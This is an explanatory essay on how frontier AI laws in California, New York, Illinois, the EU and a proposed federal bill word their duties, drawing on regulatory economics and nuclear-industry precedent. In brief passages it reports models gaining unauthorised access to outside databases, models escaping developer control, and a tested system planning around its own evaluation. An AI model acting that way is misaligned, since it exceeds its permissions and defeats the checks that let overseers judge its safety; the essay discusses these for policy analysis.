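# Compliance frameworks for frontier AI developers: writing rules that are clear to follow and can be updated

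## What a compliance framework is and which laws now apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Because "most advanced" is hard to prove in court, statutes usually set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Illinois sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Only a few companies are at the centre of the debate. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release,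 according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

A compliance framework consists of the duties a law imposes, the accepted ways to meet them, the checks, the dates and the procedure for changing any of these. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law of July 2026 that has all five parts. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document stating how they assess and reduce severe risks. A developer can meet an Illinois duty by complying with a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. An independent auditor checks the developer every year. Some duties start in 2027 and others in 2028. From 2029, a state agency must recommend updates to the law in an annual report to the legislature.

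Most companies that use AI never train a frontier model. A hospital that drafts letters with a chatbot uses another company's model, so the rules that concern it are about use. The European Union's AI Act contains some of these rules. Since August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a business that uses an AI system to make a deepfake has had to disclose that the content is artificial. Such a rule works because the business controls whether the harm happens.

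Frontier models raise a different worry, because a model that can talk a novice through building a weapon can do so for any customer who gets past its safeguards. The hospital can neither test for that ability nor remove it. Some of the feared events involve no customer, such as a thief copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model escaping its developer's control before release. Legislators have written their definitions around events this severe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a kind the act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

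Smaller incidents have already happened. *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It also notes that developers hold much of the technical expertise needed to manage such risks. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent good safety practices, that their incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. If all of this is right, the state can't leave safety to the companies, but it also can't tell them in much detail what to do.

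### One duty written four ways

How a rule is worded determines how much the state has to know. For example, a legislature could write a duty to test whether a model can help with biological weapons in at least four ways. None of the illustrative wordings comes from a statute.

- A prescriptive rule names the specific action a company must take or avoid. "Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must put the agency's 300 pathogen questions to it, with its safety filters switched off, and file the scores within ten days."
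- An outcome-based rule names the result to be achieved and leaves the means to the company. "By the day of release, the developer must know, to within five percentage points, how far the model raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon." A harsher version would put a ceiling on the increase itself.
- A principle-based rule speaks in general terms, and its content becomes settled only when someone applies it. "The developer must take reasonable care to find out whether the model could help anyone make a biological weapon."
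- A management-based rule requires a company to make its own risk plan, follow it and keep records of having done so. "The developer must publish a plan for testing its models for help with biological weapons, carry it out before each release, and keep the results for five years."

Now suppose the next model is no better at answering pathogen questions but can plan and run laboratory work by itself for days. Under the prescriptive rule, the developer complies by asking its 300 questions and filing the scores, and the dangerous ability goes untested. Under the outcome-based rule, the developer is in breach if its measurement was wrong, but it is not obvious how anyone would find out, since nobody can ethically run the real experiment. Under the principle-based rule, a regulator or court decides whether a careful developer would have tested for laboratory work, and the developer may not learn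 the answer until after release. Under the management-based rule, whether the ability is tested depends on whether the developer thought of laboratory work when writing its plan and, if it did not, whether an official can object.

Schuett and colleagues call the prescriptive kind "rule-based" and place it at one end of a spectrum, with principles at the other. A single law can include duties from several points on that spectrum, as existing laws do. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (an event such as serious harm from a model), a duty almost at the prescriptive end. The duty to have a safety framework, which covers testing for biological weapons, is management-based because the developer sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses its models against them. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan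 introduced in July 2026, has a principle-based standard that two honest assessors could easily apply differently. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers reduce risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

### The design problem

The prescriptive wording is the easiest of the four to follow and enforce because it fixes the details, but those details go out of date. Leading developers now release models weeks or months apart, while a statute takes years to write, bring into force and amend.

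The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

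Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027. In April 2026, at least eight months before the act's first duties would begin, Anthropic released Mythos on a restricted basis. The model could independently find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. According to CSIS, this ability pushed the White House to consider reviewing models before release.

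Obernolte and Trahan went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. However, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence about risk that later laws can draw on.

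The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want rules that are both clear and adaptable. In a release from his office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte called for regulation that "keeps pace" with AI and promised developers "clear rules of the road". These goals can conflict, because a detail that Congress writes into law for clarity stays there until Congress amends it, unless the law gives someone else the power to change it.

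### The main instruments in December 2026

Four laws and one bill matter most to a company that sells frontier models in both the United States and Europe. They assign oversight to different kinds of agencies. Europe has the AI Office, a specialist body. New York has set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration for large developers opened in November. California and Illinois rely on agencies that handle emergencies. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53. The federal bill would create a new post in the Department of Commerce; LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tracks the bill's progress.

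| Instrument | Type | Status | Start date | Responsible authority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | EU regulation | In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Wilson Sonsini |
| California SB 53 | State law | In force | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services (incident reports) | Davis Wright Tremaine; California Legislature |
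| New York RAISE Act | State law | Signed December 2025; registration open | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT | CSIS; Chip Dispatch |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Morrison Foerster |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | Introduced 23 July 2026; not law; under revision | None | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, if enacted | LegiScan; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |

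The three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

The last row of the table is the least settled. In early September H.R. 9925 was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version of H.R. 9925, with the full text still to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would stop states from imposing new duties on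 developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the provision targets.

### Whether to regulate frontier developers at all

Some critics would rather regulate how models are used, or rely on liability, the obligation to pay for harm one has caused. A general-purpose model has countless uses, nearly all harmless, so on this view the law should step in where somebody uses a model to refuse a loan or diagnose an illness. Liability also means legislators don't need to know which safety tests work, because a company that fears a damages claim has its own reason to find out. The Trump administration's objection is mainly about cost and speed. According to CSIS, the administration worries that overregulation will discourage AI development and wants a light federal law to override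 state laws.

These alternatives are weakest against the largest feared harms. Damages are paid only after the harm occurs, a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, and victims would have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model. Rules on use do not cover a model that gets out of control inside the company that developed it. The two approaches can coexist. The FRONTIER Act would take over the rules on catastrophic risk but leave in place state rules on use and deployment, as well as generally applicable law.

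Other critics think the present laws are far too weak. None of the three states requires an official to find a model safe before its release. Under a licensing system, a company could not release a model (or, in stricter versions, train one) until a regulator approved. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Its June 2026 blueprint, reviewed in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), proposed writing recent and pending state laws into a federal one. Supporters of a ban go further. They argue that a licence for a system more capable than its makers would certify nothing if nobody can yet test whether such a system will stay under control.

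Under licensing, the regulator would have to tell safe models from unsafe ones, and few people in government have the expertise to do that. Heavy proposals have also fared poorly politically. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS counts among the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes such a requirement. Analysts for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The FRONTIER Act falls between the heavy and narrow approaches. Companies could release models without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary determination, or 90 days, renewable, on a full written finding.

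The case for a framework can also be made without taking a particular view of the risk. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. No federal statute on frontier AI existed at the time. LawAI, a legal research institute, said the episode showed the need to deal with such dangers in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". It considered the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act, the best attempt at a federal framework so far. Agreement that a framework was needed did not extend to the draft's text. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)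 reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

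## Choosing how specific each duty should be

Legislators or an agency can decide what a duty requires before companies act, or they can leave officials and courts to decide case by case afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this choice largely as a matter of cost. It calls a law whose content is set in advance a rule, and a law whose content is set afterwards a standard. A standard in this sense is based on a principle, such as taking reasonable care. "Principle" is the clearer word for it, because "standard" can also mean a technical document that engineers write.

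A rule takes more work to write than a principle, because its drafters must find out beforehand which conduct is right, but it takes less work to apply. Each time a principle is applied, the company's lawyers have to predict how an official will read it, and the official then has to decide what it required in that case. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how often the duty will come up. Millions of drivers use the same kinds of road, so studying the roads once and posting a speed limit saves work overall. If the law only banned "unreasonable" speed, every driver and every traffic court would have to work out the right speed again. For a duty that comes up only a dozen times before it goes out of date, a rule may never save enough work to justify the research.

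Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than principles, since they can easily find out what a rule requires before they act. He separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A ban on releasing any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would be a crude rule, because it would catch harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. A forty-page version with adjustments for what each model can do would make fewer such mistakes but would still be a rule. So the common complaint that rules catch the wrong cases is partly a complaint about simple rules.

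### When a rule pays for itself

Suppose a rule on pre-release testing takes 20 units of work to write and 1 unit each time someone decides whether a release complies. A principle on the same subject takes 2 units to write and 3 per decision. The rule takes 18 more units to write but saves 2 per decision, so the two break even at 9 decisions.

| Decisions before the rule is obsolete | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the principle |
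|---|---|---|
| 8 (four months) | 28 | 26 |
| 9 (break-even) | 29 | 29 |
| 24 (one year) | 44 | 74 |

If six developers each release four models a year, there are 24 decisions to make. A specific rule is much cheaper than a general principle if it lasts the whole year. The principle is slightly cheaper if a new kind of model makes the rule obsolete after four months, when only 8 decisions have been made.

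An agency could replace the obsolete rule, but writing a new one from scratch every four months would cost 60 units a year. Adding 24 for the decisions brings the total to 84, which is still more than the principle's 74. If the agency could instead revise the old rule for less than 15 units each time, the rule would again cost less than the principle. Rapid technical change is therefore a strong argument against rules mainly where revision is expensive, as it is when the details sit in a statute. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Kaplow to technology law and similarly argues that clarity in advance, the great strength of rules, becomes a liability in fast-moving fields because costly rulemaking hinders adaptation.

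The example leaves out harm, which matters most. A developer can satisfy an outdated rule and still release a dangerous model, and an official applying a principle can approve one. If the harm from a missed danger is valued at 1,000 units, a one-percentage-point difference in the chance of missing it is worth 10 units, five times the gap between rule and principle in the four-month case. For catastrophic risks, the choice should usually depend on how each option affects developers' conduct rather than on savings in drafting and legal advice.

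### Whether clear duties make developers more careful

An uncertain legal standard can lead a company to take too little care or too much. The paper usually cited for this result is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). A company that knows what the law requires can do it, while a vague duty may tempt it to cut corners and hope to get away with it. But a company unsure of its duty may also take too much care, spending more on a precaution than the harm it prevents would cost.

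Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, model mathematically how a company chooses how much risk to impose on others. More risk brings the company a larger benefit B and others a larger expected harm L. The best level for society is the one where a little more risk would benefit the company exactly as much as it would harm others. If the law sets its limit there, everyone knows the limit, and violators pay for all the harm they cause, the company will take risk up to the limit and no further.

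Now let the company be unsure where a court will put the limit. Call F the probability that the court finds the company over it. The company expects to gain B − F × L. Starting from the best level for society, a little more risk changes that expected gain by

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

where L′ is the extra harm and F′ is the extra chance of liability. If the result is positive, the company takes more risk than it should. If it is negative, the company is too cautious. The term (1 − F) × L′ is the temptation, since the company may escape liability and leave others to bear the extra harm. The term F′ × L pulls the other way, because a slightly riskier choice makes the company more likely to pay for everything, including harm that the law would have permitted.

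Two invented cases show both effects. In the first, a developer expects its model to cause 100 units of harm. Another week of testing would cost 10 units and reduce the harm to 95, so society would lose more than it gained. But the extra week would also cut the chance that a court finds the developer careless from 50% to 40%. Its expected damages would fall from 50 to 38, a saving of 12, so it runs the test. In the second, the extra testing also costs 10 but reduces the harm from 100 to 85, so society would gain from it. However, only half of all failures come to light, so the developer's chance of having to pay is 25% without the testing and 20% with it. Its expected damages would fall only from 25 to 17, a saving of 8, so it skips the test.

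The form of the penalty also affects how much care companies take. If violators pay only for the harm above what the law permits, companies in Calfee and Craswell's analysis may be too careless but never too cautious. Companies that dislike risk tend to be more cautious when they face full damages. Large penalties also encourage caution, and *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites the 1986 article for the point that uncertainty combined with large penalties encourages inefficient overcompliance. A fixed fine gives the right incentive only when it equals the extra harm from taking slightly more risk divided by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. If the fine is smaller, companies take too little care.

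Either case could apply to ordinary harms from frontier AI. For catastrophes, the model points towards too little care, because no company can pay damages beyond what it owns, and a fixed fine that is small next to the revenue from a major release will not make up the difference. The model leaves out worries about reputation and harsher future laws, which may lead developers to take more care.

So clear duties make developers more responsible only if the vague duties they replace produced too little care and the clear ones set the right level. Where vagueness has made developers cautious, a clear rule shows them how far they can relax. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, is more favourable to clarity, concluding that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions. But a compliant position can still be unsafe if the rule is too weak.

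A perfectly clear duty can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety with strict penalties. One company creates a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. If only the specialist faces a minimum, and it is weak, the final product can be less safe than with no regulation. This is plausibly because the creator can rely on the specialist to reach the minimum and so has less reason to invest in safety. Appropriate minimums on both companies raised both safety and performance. These results come from a mathematical model, not from observed companies, but they show that clarity alone doesn't guarantee more care.

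Companies have their own reasons to want clear rules. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), which summarises a law-and-economics paper by Baker and Raskolnikov, argues that uncertainty harms firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. Baker and Raskolnikov add that greater uncertainty may change a company's compliance effort only slightly while costing it a lot of money. They are therefore not surprised that sophisticated corporations lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. A frontier developer's request for clear rules is therefore good evidence that uncertainty is expensive, but weak evidence that clarity would make its models safer.

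Unclear rules do burden developers. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites a growing number of studies and surveys in which uncertainty about AI regulation leads to hesitant investment and uneven readiness to comply. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them, lists missing guidance and doubts about how to interpret new rules among the factors that can slow development. Both papers cover AI developers in general, most of which are much smaller than the frontier companies. The legislature may also have wanted some delay before a dangerous model is released.

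### Naming the action or naming the result

Prescriptive rules are easy to follow and enforce. They also treat all companies alike, at least formally, and make the legislature or agency answerable for whether the required action was worthwhile. But, as Schuett and colleagues explain, drafters must already know what adequate conduct looks like. A company gains little by inventing something better, and it may comply without caring whether the required actions reduce risk, or look for a loophole.

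*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, compares asking whether a car has brakes with asking whether it stops within a certain distance under normal conditions. For an AI agent, the equivalent questions are whether it has any safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and how many attacks succeed under a standard set of tests. A developer could pass the first test with a filter that stops almost nothing. The main argument for outcome-based rules is that a test like the second is harder to pass with little effort and leaves the developer free to change its methods as better ones appear.

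The main argument against duties that require a result is that the result can be hard to measure. A car maker can brake a thousand times on a test track, but nobody can wait to see how often a model contributes to a pandemic. Regulators therefore have to use a substitute, such as a test score, and a company can improve the score without improving the result. Schuett and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal as a stark case of gaming a rule. The company's diesel cars had software that recognised the emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns of a further problem with frontier AI, which is that the system under examination can itself "read the check and plan around it".

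Someone also has to choose the passing score. *Who Can Say No?* observes that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through, so using a number shifts the judgement to the people who choose it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that acting too early or updating too slowly could lock the wrong measure into law, and that measure might have no relation to risk.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds a strong case for attaching measurable criteria to the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems be robust. It proposes a general technical standard, with further standards built on it for individual fields such as healthcare. This approach is more promising for a system that reads X-rays than for a frontier model, because a general-purpose model isn't limited to one field and a test designed for one use can miss a danger in another.

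Even a precise standard may give a company less certainty than it expects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that, under US common law, certification against a standard will almost never settle a negligence case by itself. Courts look at the facts and weigh the burden of further precautions against the harm they would have prevented. A developer could pass every test in the standard and still lose because it did not run another inexpensive test that would have found the problem.

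### Eight questions for each duty

Since a single law can mix several kinds of rule, Schuett and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding how specific each duty should be. It distinguishes three levels of rules: legislation passed by a parliament, regulation issued by an agency, and voluntary standards written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each level adds detail to the one above it, so legislation is usually the most general and voluntary standards the most specific.

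The procedure has two sets of four questions. One set determines the most detail the duty can support at any level, and the other determines who should write that detail.

| Question | How the answer affects the duty |
|---|---|
| **How specific at most?** | |
| How well do experts understand the risks? | If they understand them poorly, a specific duty may miss the danger or burden companies for nothing. |
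| Is it clear what conduct would reduce the risks? | Specific duties make sense once good practice exists and does not vary much between companies. |
| How important is legal certainty? | The more important it is, the more specific the duty should usually be. |
| How well do companies' incentives fit the aim of the law? | A poor fit favours specific duties, or close oversight of general ones. |
| **Who should specify it?** | |
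| How much do the legislature, regulator and standards bodies know? | A body without the relevant expertise and information should not write detailed rules. |
| How often will the details change, and how hard is it to change them? | Details that change often belong with the body that can update them most easily. |
| How well do that body's incentives fit the aim of the law? | A standards body that industry dominates may neglect harm to others; a regulator may neglect the cost to innovation. |
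| Can the body above oversee the body below? | It should delegate only if it can supervise the work or take it back. |

Schuett and colleagues include Kaplow's point about frequency only in their follow-up questions, where they suggest asking how often companies have to perform the conduct and how many actors the law covers. The point deserves more weight because a handful of frontier developers can ask a regulator what a duty means, which thousands of companies could not do.

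Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. Two of them, reporting facts about a model and preventing its misuse, fall almost at opposite ends of the scale from specific to general duties.

Reporting suits a specific duty. It is fairly clear which categories of information a government should request, and many developers already publish model cards, which describe a model and how it performs. Companies also have a motive to withhold information to protect their intellectual property. Regulators can write the details themselves, since they routinely collect information and are less likely than a standards body to be swayed by industry. They would still benefit from asking companies and civil society what to request.

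The best methods for preventing misuse keep changing. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human ratings of their answers. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues cited research suggesting that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A law that named the older method would have held developers to it. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the duty to prevent misuse should stay general and that even standards bodies should not list required techniques. Those bodies could instead set objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks. Such objectives would be outcome-based rules, and compliance with them can be hard to measure.

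A hypothetical law illustrates how the two duties might be written at each level. For reporting, the statute requires developers to give the agency information about every new frontier model. The agency's regulation lists twenty items, including training compute and the results of dangerous-capability tests, with a deadline for each. A technical standard specifies the file format. For misuse, the statute requires effective measures to prevent and detect serious misuse, and the regulation does little more than define which kinds of misuse count as serious. The technical standard describes how to measure resistance to jailbreaks but leaves the choice of defence to the developer.

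The other seven practices fall between these extremes or near one end. Protecting model weights falls in the middle because attacks specific to AI are a young field of study, but national security experts already know a great deal about keeping secrets from hostile states. Rules for marking AI-generated content can be fairly specific because existing standards for tracing the origin of digital content provide a start. Duties to screen training data or to do safety research should remain general. Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong. Their caution seems right, since the framework's questions are more useful for exposing a bad reason to add detail than for finding exactly how much to add.

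### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues conclude from these results that legislators should begin with general duties, such as reducing the risks from frontier models to an acceptable level, and write specific rules only where the details are ready. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. As good practice emerges and regulators learn more, the regime should probably move towards specific rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) applies this approach to the United Kingdom, proposing principle-based requirements and a regulator that can adapt them as the technology changes.

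This plan involves heavy oversight. Regulators would have investigative powers and could order a developer to correct its practices. Before each release, they might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent third parties would test models for dangerous capabilities and check that developers had followed their own policies.

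The recommendation of general duties would be hard to defend without that oversight. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and under their procedure such a difference favours either specific duties or close supervision. They admit that a company that cannot be trusted with a general duty may also game a specific one. The American states have so far adopted the general duties faster than the supervision. In Illinois, for example, the annual audits do not start until 2028.

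The recommendation rests on seven assumptions from 2024, and Schuett and colleagues say that a regime with more rules might be better if any of them is wrong. The events of 2026 support some of these assumptions more than others.

Risks still seem to be poorly understood and to change quickly. A detailed testing rule written in 2024 might well have left out the skill at finding software vulnerabilities that made Anthropic's Mythos a concern for the White House in 2026.

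The assumption that many safety practices are still nascent is now only partly true. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary in 2024, but it is now a legal duty in California, and similar duties are due to begin in New York and Illinois. Legislators evidently consider the practice settled enough to require, but they have not settled what a framework should contain. Illinois, for example, leaves each developer to define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A specific rule can therefore require developers to publish a framework, but most of the framework's content is not yet ready to be set by rule.

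Developers are probably still best placed to invent new safety practices, since the 2026 Carnegie study of California's law found that they still hold much of the technical expertise. But their incentives remain a concern. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a laboratory facing a block on a decision worth years of work can withdraw from a supervision agreement, restructure, or move the work elsewhere. Some developers, including OpenAI, support a federal law, but this does not remove the concern, because a company can want clear, uniform rules for commercial reasons.

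The assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access to information has weakened the most in 2026. The testing agreements of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the new enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office let officials get information that most regulators could not get in 2024. The improvement is uneven, since California and Illinois rely on emergency-management agencies, whose main experience is with other kinds of disaster.

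Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, just as it is easier to spot a flawed bridge design than to produce a good one. But the evidence is thin, and a legislature that adopts general duties is relying on an ability that few regulators have yet had to demonstrate. Illinois gives the annual check to independent auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would give the central judgement about risks and benefits to outside assessors, rather than to regulators. The US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, which shows that officials are willing to make such judgements, but not whether they make them well.

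The last assumption is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty because they are few and very rich. This is still reasonable for the largest companies, but less so for a new entrant that has just crossed a compute threshold. It also concerns only whether a company can afford the uncertainty, and one with billions in revenue can pay any number of lawyers and still take too little care, for the reasons Calfee and Craswell give.

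Overall, the 2026 evidence still favours general duties for testing and preventing misuse. It also strengthens the case for specific reporting rules, because regulators who can now see what happens inside the companies can better judge what to ask for.

### Objections to general duties

Critics object that general duties favour companies with large legal teams. Kaplow's analysis supports this objection, since each company must pay to predict what a principle will mean. Suppose, in the invented example above, that two of the three units per decision fall on the developer. A company with four releases a year then pays 8 units a year, which would matter little to a very large company but might matter to a start-up. More detailed rules may not solve this problem. Schuett and colleagues note that compliance with a long list of very technical requirements can also be expensive to check, while some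 principles are easy to follow. A small developer gains most from a short, plain rule. *Who Can Say No?* suggests duties in proportion to a model's capability and supervisory services that smaller developers could share, though it says these would probably narrow the gap between large and small developers without closing it.

General duties are also hard to enforce. An official who says that a developer's testing was inadequate has to argue the case against people who know the model far better. Two officials may reach different decisions, and a company given the stricter one may reasonably call it arbitrary. Publishing decisions would help with both problems. Once a regulator has explained why it accepted one developer's tests, the next developer knows what will probably pass, and each decision starts to take less work, closer to what applying a rule takes. The regulator must then say when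 an old decision no longer applies, or the published cases will go out of date as a rule would.

The most serious objection is that officials who learn what good practice is from the companies they supervise may come to accept whatever those companies already do. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and companies to collaborate, but acknowledge the danger that industry could capture the regulator. *Who Can Say No?* is stricter and says that laboratories must not write the rules they are judged by.

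Detailed rules would not end the regulator's dependence on developers, because the drafters need advice on what to require, and in 2026 many of the people who can give it still work for the developers. A rule written with their help could keep the companies' preferred method in place for years while looking more independent than it was. Under a general duty, the regulator can at least reject the method at the next release, if it has staff who can recognise a bad method and the legal power to refuse it.

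## What other regulated industries show

Dangerous industries have been regulated with every kind of rule, from the very detailed to the very general, so there is some record of how each kind turns out. The fullest review of that record, the US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), concluded that claims for one kind of rule over another are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. Catastrophes are rare, so ten years without one is weak evidence that the rules are working. Of the five cases most relevant here (nuclear power, offshore oil, building, pollution control and banking), only pollution control offers a good statistical comparison. The evidence from the other four is historical, and in each case several things changed at once.

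The committee sorts rules by whether they specify a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to the risk or the overall risk. A prescriptive rule specifies a means of dealing with one contributor, while most outcome-based rules specify an end for one contributor. A management-based rule specifies a management system as the means of dealing with the overall risk. The fourth type is a general duty not to cause harm, backed by liability.

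Officials often call management-based rules "performance-based". The committee considers this a mistake, and Coglianese and Thomas Menzies make the same criticism in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). Management-based rules require a company to make a sound plan and carry it out properly, not to have fewer accidents. An oil company that does this complies even if it has a blowout, while a company with a poor plan breaks the rule even if nothing goes wrong.

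### Nuclear power: detailed rules and an accident they missed

The United States has licensed reactors under detailed technical regulations, known as Part 50, since 1956. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the regulator had concentrated on large equipment failures and neglected small ones that operators could make worse. It also warned that such voluminous regulations could reduce safety, because companies and officials came to equate compliance with safety.

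The sociologist Charles Perrow later called such events "normal accidents". In his account, which the National Academies adopt, small failures happen all the time in a complex plant, and occasionally two or more combine in a way that defeats the safety devices. A regulator can't write a rule for every combination, even if it has one for each failure it knows about.

From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supplemented its detailed rules with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are to damage the core. This let officials focus more on the equipment that mattered most. American plants became more reliable over the same period, but the change in regulation can't explain all of the improvement. The industry had set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and competition in electricity markets rewarded plants that kept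 running.

Risk estimates can also mislead. In late 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run several weeks past the inspection date officials had wanted, partly because of a risk calculation. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

The shift was possible only because experts had good data. The NRC had years of records of how often pumps and valves fail, and it posts at least two inspectors permanently at each plant. Frontier AI has neither advantage yet. No existing estimate of how often a model fails to refuse requests for help with a weapon would still hold for the next model, and no American law puts resident inspectors in a developer's offices.

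### Part 53: rewriting the rules for new reactors

Part 50 had another weakness, which took longer to show. It was written for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. As the NRC (2026) explained when it issued a new framework called Part 53, many new designs work differently, so their developers had to seek exemptions from requirements that didn't fit their reactors. Under Part 53, they no longer need those exemptions. They can use risk analysis to work out much of what safety requires of their own reactor, and the NRC is publishing nine guidance documents to help them.

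Congress called for such a framework in a 2019 law. The NRC published a proposal in October 2024 and issued the final rule on 25 March 2026, almost two years before its deadline. Even an expert agency that beat its deadline took about seven years to update rules that no longer fitted the technology. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional. The older routes stay open (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026), so a company with a conventional design can keep using the rules it knows.

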